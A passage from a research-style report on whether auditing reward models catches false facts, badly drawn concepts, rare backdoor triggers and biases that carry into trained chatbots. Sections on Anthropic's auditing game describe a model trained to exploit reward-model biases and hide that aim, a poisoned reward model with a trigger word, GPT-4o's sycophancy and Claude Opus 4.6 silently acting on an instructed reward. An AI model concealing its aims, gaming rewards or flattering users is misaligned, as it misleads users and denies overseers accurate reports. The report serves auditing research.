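| Maths | Skywork | 71.6 | 66.7 | 60.7 |
| Maths | Both | 71.6 | 61.7 | 57.9 |
| Factuality | Tulu | 69.1 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Factuality | Skywork | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| Factuality | Both | 74.7 | 74.3 | 73.3 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that the base model matters overwhelmingly in some areas, such as maths, which Qwen is known to be good at. The table only partly supports this. Qwen led Llama by ten points with both collections but by less than one point with the Tulu data. The maths test has only 183 questions, so a difference of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

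On factuality, which tests whether a reward model can spot errors in an answer, the preference data mattered more than the base model. Replacing the Tulu pairs with the Skywork pairs lowered all three scores by 8 to 13 points, while the scores of the three base models differed by at most about six points when the data was the same. The Tulu collection is more than three times as large, which may explain part of its advantage. Still, a given base model presumably had the same factual knowledge before training on either dataset, so the pairs seem to affect how much the score reflects that knowledge.

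None of this shows whether a particular fact passes from a base model into the score. To test that, researchers could look for athletes whose sport one base model names correctly and another gets wrong, then train a reward model from each on identical preference pairs that never mention those athletes. If the second reward model scored its base model's wrong answers above the correct ones, the error must have come from pretraining. The test would not require tracing how either model looks up the sport, which nobody can yet do.

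## Whether unreadable recall defeats an audit

An auditor could discover that a reward model has inherited the wrong sport for an athlete without knowing how the network looks up the sport. An unreadable lookup hinders some audits more than others, depending on the fault the auditor is looking for.

### Treating the lookup as a closed box

The Google DeepMind researchers who could not explain the athlete lookup put the equivalent of six or seven months' full-time work into the project. They took their failure as evidence against the goal of explaining everything in a network, but they still thought the insides of language models were worth studying. They recommended treating the early layers as a closed box, reading the facts that come out of it, and studying how later layers use them.

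A language model first uses a table to replace each token with a stored list of numbers. Researchers study what the list represents without trying to explain how the table works. The Google DeepMind researchers suggest viewing the early MLP layers as an extension of this table from single tokens to whole names. The comparison is imperfect because a vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, while there are vastly more possible strings of tokens. But in Pythia, the text before a name hardly affected the lookup, so these layers seem only to supply facts about the name there. The researchers concluded that leaving the layers' inner workings unexplained loses little.

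The same approach could work on a reward model. Researchers could take the internal numbers at the end of "LeBron James", just after the lookup, and replace them with those for a baseball player. If the model then scored "baseball" above "basketball", that would show that its score depends on what the lookup supplies, however the lookup works. None of the experiments on reward models described so far did this. The closest is Nadaf's test of directions for concepts such as agreement, which involved no stored facts.

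The researchers acknowledge that without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to confirm that one has found every fact the box supplies. But they say one can measure how much of the model's performance the known facts explain. Suppose a reward model picks the right answer on 90% of factual pairs, but on only 60% when researchers replace the box's output with its average. If supplying only the identified facts raises accuracy to 87%, those facts account for 27 of the 30 lost points, or 90%.

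This figure is an average over the test pairs, so the missing 10% could be spread across thousands of obscure athletes or concentrated in one subject, such as drug doses. A fact that matters only for prompts outside the test doesn't affect the figure. The measurement is therefore useful to an auditor concerned with typical prompts, but much less so to one concerned with rare ones.

### Memorised facts and readable reasoning

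Soon after the study appeared, Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, expressed hope that little of the computation people care about depends on unreadable memorisation. People might still recognise the circuits that use the facts behind a dangerous ability, even if they could not trace those facts or list them all.

This hope is probably less reassuring for a reward model than for a chatbot. When a reward model compares "baseball" with what it has stored about James, the comparison may well be a short, readable step. But that step is the same whether the stored sport is right or wrong, so an auditor who understood it perfectly would still need to know which sport the model has stored.

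Chan also worried about memorised strings that have no structure. People who publish test sets often include a canary string, a long random code that helps developers keep the test out of their training data. Some language models can reproduce these codes anyway. Chan thought that a large enough sparse autoencoder would probably have a feature for Michael Jordan, but was unsure how it would handle a one-off code. If a reward model had learned to respond to such a code, an auditor examining its features might see no sign of it.

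### Checking a rule and checking a table

If a reward model lowers its score for hedging in 300 varied answers, it will probably do so in the next one too. An auditor can check a general rule like this with a moderate sample. But finding that the model correctly recalls LeBron James's sport is almost no evidence that it correctly recalls Aaron Judge's.

The Google DeepMind study covered 1,500 athletes, and the researchers expected even the small Pythia 2.8B to know more than 50,000 facts. Testing 1,500 facts would cover at most 3% of them. If an auditor drew those 1,500 at random and found 30 errors, the best estimate would be about 1,000 errors in 50,000 facts, but the auditor would have identified only 30. If the sample contained no errors, the auditor could be 95% confident that at most about 0.2% of the facts, or 100 in 50,000, were wrong.

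Even these estimates need a random sample of the facts stored in a model, and nobody has a list of those facts to draw from. The 1,500 athletes are not such a sample, because the researchers kept only those whose sport the model already got right.

Compiling the facts and a reliable answer for each is a bigger problem than computing power. Scoring a true and a false answer for each of 50,000 facts takes 100,000 scores, fewer than Christian and colleagues needed to rank every one-token answer to a single question.

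A readable lookup might supply the list of facts, but it could not show which ones are true, since that depends on the world outside the network. The researchers at Google DeepMind also question whether explaining how the lookup is organised would be useful if its intermediate steps had no meaning. One alternative they suggest is to ask why a network gives an answer instead of how. This would use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. An auditor who found one wrong sport could then look for the training documents that contributed to the error and check what else they got wrong.

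### A false fact

The most obvious failure is that the network has stored something false, so the reward model scores a wrong answer above the right one. An auditor can catch this by comparing the model's scores for true and false answers to the same question.

Reward models do seem to use stored facts in this way. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracks the score of a reward model, built on a language model with 32 billion weights, as it processes an answer. When the question was the capital of Italy, plain "Rome" scored highest. Adding "also known as The Eternal City" lowered the score at first, but it partly recovered once the model had processed the whole phrase. Adding "also known as The City of Love", a nickname usually given to Paris, lowered the score. The two additions are about equally long, so length is unlikely to explain the difference, though the model may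 just give higher scores to familiar phrases.

For the much larger factuality test in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers from language models, along with answers the models wrote when told to include subtle errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to pick the most accurate answer in each set of four, and discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed.

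Reward models scored lowest on the test when all the wrong answers were natural mistakes. An audit that relies on deliberate errors may therefore make a reward model look better informed than it is. Natural mistakes may be harder to catch because they are often ones that many language models share. If GPT-4o and Claude both made the same mistake, the test could even mark the false answer as correct.

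Results from text generators are discouraging for the use of internal readings to find errors without an answer key. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested a probe that predicted whether a model's answer was correct. Overall, the probe beat the best prediction from the prompt alone by 2.4 percentage points, which was within the noise, and on obscure items it did 2.5 points worse. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports small but reliable gains from adding internal numbers to information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, ROC-AUC rose by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model.

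*Geometry of Confabulation* gives a reason to expect little from looking inside a model for signs that its answers are correct. Correctness depends on the world as well as the answer, and a model need not represent it. If a network has stored baseball as James's sport, nothing inside it has to mark the entry as false.

### A concept drawn too widely or too narrowly

A reward model may also have a concept with the wrong boundaries. For example, it might treat any answer with a citation as well-sourced, or treat only newspapers as reliable.

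*Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives an example from a test on pairs of answers that reward models had judged correctly. The researchers added a sentence to the worse answer calling it helpful and safe, and a warning to the better answer that it might be harmful or misleading. In one pair, about when the Declaration of Independence was signed, these additions made the wrong date score higher. The concept of a safe answer apparently also covered answers that were merely described as safe. The warning makes this reading less certain, because a person might also reasonably trust an answer less if it came with one.

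A concept like this works as a rule, so an auditor who thinks of the right edit needs only a moderate number of examples to expose it. Such a concept may also be easier to repair than scattered errors. For the newer 8-billion-weight Skywork model, a learned correction restored the right preference on 81% of the harmlessness pairs with added sentences, compared with about a fifth of the reworded pairs.

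Even a reward that people can read in full may define a concept badly. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined FactGRPO, a training method whose reward is a formula based on how many of an answer's claims have support. An irrelevant true claim earned as much as a relevant one, so a model could raise its reward by adding irrelevant facts. Because the reward was a formula, the researchers could trace the problem to a relevance term that had too little weight. With a learned reward model, an auditor could find the same preference by editing answers and seeing how their scores change, but would have no such term to inspect.

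### A fact that the score ignores

A network may hold the right fact without using it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a text generator chose the wrong answer. In one setting, a probe on the final layer still identified the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times as often as chance. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that some wrong answers involved facts the model held but rarely produced. Reinforcement learning made recall more reliable by rewarding the model's own occasional correct answers, without teaching it anything new.

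What a model knows depends partly on how it is tested. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines knowledge relative to a particular method of scoring answers. A base model might give the correct answer, "basketball", a higher probability than "baseball", while the reward model built from it gives both the same score. The fact would then count as known by one method and unknown by the other. An auditor with access to both models could look for such cases by comparing the two rankings.

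A probe alone cannot identify this failure. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns that a probe can be right where a model is wrong even if no information is lost before the output. In its example, a model always chooses the same option, although one of its output scores reveals the correct option every time. Reward models raise a different difficulty. The Skywork model's scoring layer reduces 4,096 numbers to one, so the score cannot preserve most of what a probe could read from those numbers.

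An auditor would therefore need to combine a probe with a counterfactual pair. If the probe shows that the network stores the right sport, but changing the sport in the answer doesn't affect the score, the reward model isn't using that fact. More preference pairs about factual accuracy might train a reward model to use what it already stores, as the RewardBench 2 results suggest. But if what it stores is false, those pairs could strengthen its preference for a wrong answer.

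### A rare memorised trigger

The hardest failure to catch is a reaction to a specific word or string that almost never appears. If one prompt in a million contained it, an auditor who tested 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes a reward model that other researchers had poisoned during training so that one meaningless word in the prompt would reverse its preferences. On the harmlessness pairs, a classifier using sparse features distinguished pairs with the trigger word from ordinary ones with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for one using raw internal numbers. Suppressing the features that the word activated restored the right preference on 95% of the triggered pairs. However, the classifier was trained on examples containing the word. A known trigger therefore leaves a trace that auditors can detect and largely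 remove, but they would usually have to find the trigger first.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied that search in text generators, assuming that the auditor knew which bad behaviour to look for but had no access to the training data. When they tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, and no method reliably found every trigger. They had also put the trigger among the candidates, so an auditor without that help should expect to do worse.

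More encouragingly, a trigger that the researchers had tied to one politician also worked with other politicians' names. If triggers often spread to related names, an auditor might find one without guessing it exactly. Auditors are least likely to find a trigger that is a random code, because it has no related names.

### Explanations that people need not read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is working on a different response to unreadable networks. It wants computers to find and check explanations of a model's behaviour, even if no person could follow them. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that this is less demanding than finding explanations people can understand.

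The explanation must still distinguish between different causes of the same behaviour. A model might predict that a camera will show a smiling face because someone is standing there or because someone has tampered with the camera. *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) links this to reward with the example of a robot arm that was meant to grasp a ball but learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp it. With a reward model, an auditor would want to know whether an answer scores well because it matches a stored fact or because it sounds like answers people tend to approve.

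ARC hopes that finding explanations is feasible because a computer can search for them once there is a formal definition and a way to check candidates. If an explanation were no larger than the model, training could improve the two together. ARC offers the Game of Life as a counterexample to that assumption about size. The simple rules governing its grid of cells might take 200 bits to write down, while a regularity in the grid might depend on one pattern of 250 cells, which would take more bits to specify than the rules. But a pattern that appears often enough to matter should also turn up in a search that uses about as much computation as the simulation. ARC therefore conjectures that finding an explanation need not require more computation than finding and running the model, though it reports neither a strong argument for the worst case nor a clear counterexample.

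Memorised facts are awkward for this plan. ARC's list of open problems includes weights that may have no explanation beyond fitting an average in the data. In a critical series of posts that ARC recommends, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi asks which facts an explanation can accept as brute facts. It may have to accept that "Obama" follows "Barack", but if it also accepted as a brute fact that a model always behaves well when asked, it could conceal deception.

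ARC replied in 2026 that we should prefer explanations built on simple facts. The link between the two names takes very few weights, whereas the claim about good behaviour is about as complicated as the whole model. An explanation of a reward model could then list James's sport as a fact, but would have to derive a general preference for true answers from how the model uses such facts. ARC cannot yet do this for a full-sized language model.

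ARC has also worked on getting a model to report what it knows by training an additional network, called a reporter. This can work only if the relevant distinction can be learned from examples; otherwise, even perfect labels would not be enough. This condition seems to hold for the athletes, since probes trained on labelled names can already identify their sports.

When people cannot answer a question reliably, a reporter trained on their judgements could learn to predict those judgements, including the mistakes, much as a reward model can. Even an honest reporter would repeat the error if the network had stored the wrong sport for James. A reporter could help to find facts that don't affect the score, but it cannot independently check whether stored facts are true.

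In ARC's experiments on small language models, a method inspired by its work on explanations estimated the probability of rare outputs better than random sampling did, but no better than searching for inputs that produce those outputs. ARC notes that such searches can fail in theory.

### What the closed box costs an auditor

The table separates what researchers have tested on reward models from what is still inference. The last column is a judgement based on the arguments above, since no study has measured these drawbacks.

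| Failure | Way to catch it | Evidence from reward models | Cost of an unreadable lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Score true and false answers | Tested on benchmark questions | Moderate, because nobody has a full list of facts to check |
| Badly drawn concept | Edit answers or examine sparse features | Tested, for example on answers that call themselves safe | Low once someone suspects the concept |
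| Fact that the score ignores | Combine a probe with a counterfactual pair | Both methods tested separately, but not together on a stored fact | Low, because the test concerns the lookup's output |
| Rare trigger | Search for inputs that change the score | Detection tested only with a known trigger | High, because tests can miss it entirely |

How serious a problem false facts are also depends on how a developer uses the reward model. If it scores answers about a few thousand athletes, an auditor can check it against a long but finite answer key. If it scores a general chatbot, the auditor would need answers to questions that nobody has thought of yet. Rare triggers are the strongest reason to want an explanation of the lookup itself, because an auditor who has tested every known entry in a table still cannot show that it has no others.

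## Whether an audit of the reward model predicts the trained model

Developers audit a reward model because they care about the model they will train with it. If an audit shows that the reward model favours invented details, they can correct it before a chatbot learns to invent them. This assumes that the reward model's preferences will reappear in the trained model. Many do, but some can fail to transfer, and the trained model can acquire habits that the reward model never rewarded.

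### From score to habit

If training were ideal, the trained model would be easy to predict. Its probability of giving an answer would be the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, as in the formula for ideal RLHF given earlier. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a certain answer, the reward model has a flaw that makes it score that answer 10 points above every other answer, and β is 0.5. The flaw would multiply that chance by e^20, or about 485 million, relative to the other answers. The trained model would then give that answer more than 99% of the time.

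Real training only scores answers that the model happens to write. In 100,000 attempts, this model would have about a 10% chance of writing the flawed answer even once. For a simple model that picks from a fixed list of answers, the average push that basic reinforcement learning gives to answer y is proportional to

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)$$

where π is the model's current probability of giving that answer and r̄ is the average score of its answers to the prompt. If two answers both score 2 points above average, one that the model writes a fifth of the time gets 200,000 times the push of one it writes once in a million. A chatbot might therefore never learn to exploit the preference for triple spaces that Wang and colleagues found, since none of the answers they sampled contained any. Invented details are much more common and more likely to spread.

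Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a broader argument about what a trained model pursues. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's decisions at those moments concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens decisions of that kind. The robot may later learn that the button produces the reward, but training has not strengthened any tendency to seek the button. Turner therefore expects the robot to pursue something that accompanied the reward rather than the reward itself.

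One objection is that training selects for models that get high rewards. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with high rewards. If a robot earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects.

Turner limited the argument to a family of algorithms that includes PPO, a common choice for RLHF, and had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. Flaws in a reward model can still do harm if the argument is right, because a chatbot rewarded for flattery may well learn to flatter, whether or not it pursues reward. But two chatbots can earn the same scores on the training prompts and behave differently elsewhere, and inspecting the reward model won't show which one training will produce.

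### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

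Each change had looked beneficial individually. To see how that can happen, suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the signal from users' ratings adds 2. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3, flattery lowers the answer's total reward by 0.4 points. If their weight is 0.6, flattery raises it by 0.2 points. Separate audits of the two signals would give the same results at either weight, so developers need to audit the combined reward with the weights they intend to use.

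All the checks OpenAI describes were on the trained model. The company ran test sets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and safety tests aimed mostly at harm by malicious users. Experts also talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it. The test results were generally good and the users liked the model, but none of the tests required for launch measured flattery. Some experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

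The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure in such trials, so a model trained to earn good ratings would tend to do well. It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the new signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe retraining the model without that signal.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not seem alarming at the time. It rose further with GPT-5.4. By then, two-thirds of the mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality that produced only 2.5% of responses. Its responses averaged roughly 80 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

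The company then compared answers that contained the two words with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to score the answers with the words higher. This preference was consistent enough to explain why the personality had picked up the habit, though the figure doesn't show how large the preference was.

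The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. Yet as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many examples containing these words in the data it had used to train GPT-5.5, which suggests that GPT-5.5 learned the habit from an earlier model's answers.

Comparing the rewards for two answers that differed only in whether they mentioned a goblin would probably have exposed the preference before training, but nobody had a reason to test that word. Even then, the obvious prediction would have been more goblins in answers from the Nerdy personality, not in answers to all users. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward that favored goblins. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned such creatures more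 often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

### A model trained to please reward models

In both cases, OpenAI noticed odd behaviour and traced it back to a reward. Researchers at Anthropic set up a similar investigation in which they already knew the right answer. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a model trained to do the things it had learned reward models score highly, even where users would not want them.

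The researchers first invented 52 reward model biases, such as giving recipes higher scores for containing chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They had a language model write research abstracts, company memos and chat logs that presented these biases as real findings, then continued training Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents. The model learned about the biases, but this training hardly changed how often it exploited them.

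The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases, using example answers followed by reinforcement learning. A simulated reward model gave higher scores to answers that exploited those 47 biases, while the other five did not affect its scores. The researchers also trained the model to hide its aim when questioned.

The researchers measured how often the model applied a bias when it had the opportunity, such as the share of its recipes that contained chocolate. The average rate for the five unrewarded biases rose substantially during training. The model also exploited biases that were first described to it in a prompt. For example, after receiving several news articles, including one about reward models favouring code blocks, it put an unnecessary code block in an answer about solar panels.

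One of the five unrewarded biases was that Spanish answers supposedly scored higher if they contained a colour word. An auditor testing the simulated reward model would correctly find no such preference, and so would have no warning that the trained model might start adding colour words. That behaviour depended on what the trained model had stored about reward models, which an audit of the reward model cannot reveal.

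This model comes closer to pursuing reward than Turner expected, but the researchers deliberately steered it that way by giving it knowledge about reward models and then training it on examples that acted on that knowledge. Turner had allowed for something similar, since training can strengthen reward-based decisions if a model already makes them.

### The auditing game

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how Anthropic had trained it. Three had access to the model and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. After some open-ended investigation, the organisers described one of the odd behaviours to each team and asked them to find its cause and other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with training data succeeded and the fourth did not.

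All three winning teams found the small part of the training data that described the biases, using different methods. One method was to begin the model's answer with words that looked like the start of a private note about what to leave out. The model sometimes continued by saying that it should not mention reward models.

The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. That researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, checked which sparse autoencoder features activated, and found one that responded strongly to the documents about reward models. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search for training documents similar in meaning to that sentence worked just as well.

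The autoencoder was more useful when the clue had no obvious connection to reward models. Searching the training data for text similar to an omelette recipe with chocolate found only other recipes. But features for reward model biases were active while the model wrote that recipe, and switching them on and off confirmed that they influenced whether it added chocolate.

The game gives only a rough idea of which methods work best, because only four teams took part and they differed in size and experience. Marks and colleagues also warn that access to the data may have made the task unrealistically easy. A real model's training data is unlikely to include documents that explain its behaviour.

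### Newer tools for examining the trained model

Anthropic's model was not public, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built and released a similar one, based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Like Anthropic's, their model exploited biases that had been left out of its training. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers exploited them less.

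This model revealed its aim less often than Anthropic's original model did. After being trained to conceal the aim, it almost never disclosed it to an automated interrogator. Attempts to get information about the biases from the original model had succeeded 1.2% of the time when it was made to write the user's side of a conversation, and 11.4% of the time when it was made to continue a description of "the assistant". Both methods almost always failed on the new model.

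A sparse autoencoder made for the original Llama was more promising. One feature became active where the model exploited different biases, such as adding a country's population in brackets or recommending films, and also responded to the documents about reward models. In the original Llama, however, it had mostly responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers did not run an auditing game, so it is unclear whether someone who didn't know the answer would have recognised the feature's importance.

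In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that describes internal numbers in ordinary sentences. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain, one language model reads the residual stream h at a single token and writes a description, and another tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction ĥ. The researchers measure accuracy as

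$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where h̄ is the average stream. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An AI agent used the tool to audit the model from Anthropic's game. The agent found the underlying cause more often with the tool than without it, and could succeed even without the training data. In a typical success, it got the model to write a recipe with chocolate and then found descriptions that mentioned known reward model biases. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help.

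These results have some limitations. The language models inside the tool started as copies of the audited model, so they already had its knowledge of the invented biases. The tool also had to read a layer just before the middle of the network, because descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through named individual biases but did not connect them to reward models. The descriptions often included invented details, so the researchers trusted themes more when they recurred over several tokens. The tool helped the agent explain the odd behaviours but did not help the agent find significantly more of them.

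Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found a sign of reward-seeking in Claude Opus 4.6, which was not built as a test case. They asked it for a random odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas without the formula it always gave an odd number. The reward did appear in the tool's descriptions. When the researchers rewrote those descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the change back into internal numbers and added it to the model's own, odd answers became much more common. The model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, but it shows that a model can act on a reward described in its instructions without saying so.

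A simpler method needs no access to a model's internals. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before and after training. For token v following text x, the change is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

where ℓ is the score. At each position in a collection of ordinary texts, the method records the tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears in these records. The researchers suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and recording 100 tokens at each. A model trained on documents about baking may favour "cake" slightly even in text about something else, and the count makes this visible.

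For the public Llama model, the most frequent tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 biases. Versions of "AI" were the most common, and others included "chocolate", "decimal", the programming language "Kotlin" and several chemical elements. When the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, colour words also appeared, which hinted at a bias that the preference training had left out.

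However, Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to test the model's Kotlin code but not what to look for in it. The documents describing the biases might also have raised these tokens' scores whether or not the model acted on each bias.

### Repairing the reward model first

The most direct way to test whether auditing a reward model is worthwhile would be to fix the faults the audit finds, train one model on the original scores and another on the corrected ones, and compare the two. Several of the studies described earlier did not do this. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear whether removing an unwanted preference from a rubric would produce a better trained model, and they call for that experiment. Nadaf did not run it in the work on reward-lens either.

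Fein and colleagues used a reward model to choose the best of 64 answers, which comes closer to testing whether an audit predicts the trained model's behaviour. On school maths problems, correcting the length bias raised the share of correct choices only from 62.1% to 62.8%, averaged over five reward models. Choosing among finished answers doesn't change the weights of the model that wrote them, and the researchers say they did not examine how far models learn these biases during RLHF.

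In *BiasReducer* (September 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues tested how editing a reward model changes the chatbots trained on it. Their method changes only the reward direction. It learns which directions in the model's internal numbers vary with attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, then makes the score depend less on those that matter most for the data at hand. They applied it to a reward model with 7 billion weights and trained two small chatbots on the original and edited scores. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the chatbots' answers for quality, from 1 to 10, and for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, where lower is better.

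| Chatbot | Training | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original scores | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited scores | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original scores | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited scores | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

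Training on the original scores made both chatbots wordier and more sycophantic, as an audit of the reward model would have predicted. The edit prevented about three-quarters of Qwen's increase in verbosity and left Llama less verbose than before training. With the edit, answer quality improved for Qwen and stayed the same for Llama.

The sycophancy scores were low throughout, which makes those differences less convincing than the ones for verbosity. This reward model may also have been unusually well suited to editing. Of the five that Liu and colleagues edited, it improved most on two of their three bias tests. On one of these, its accuracy rose from 20% to 56%, while the other four gained between 7 and 19 points. Editing a reward model with milder faults would probably help less.

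The experiment also dealt with biases that people can name and that changing the final layer can reduce. No one has run a comparable test by correcting a false stored fact, such as the wrong sport for an athlete, and then checking whether a chatbot trained on the new scores still repeats the error.

A bias is harder to remove when it is correlated with real quality. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies a chatbot whose answers were systematically better when they contained the word "AI". Reward models trained on preferences between its answers learned to favour the word, even when trained with any of three methods designed to make them more robust. The researchers had another language model write answers to 1,000 new prompts in two versions with similar content, one containing "AI" and one without it. The reward model trained with one of the three methods, WARM, scored the "AI" version higher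 96.8% of the time. An audit could easily find this preference, but a new reward model trained on more comparisons of the same chatbot's answers would probably learn it too.
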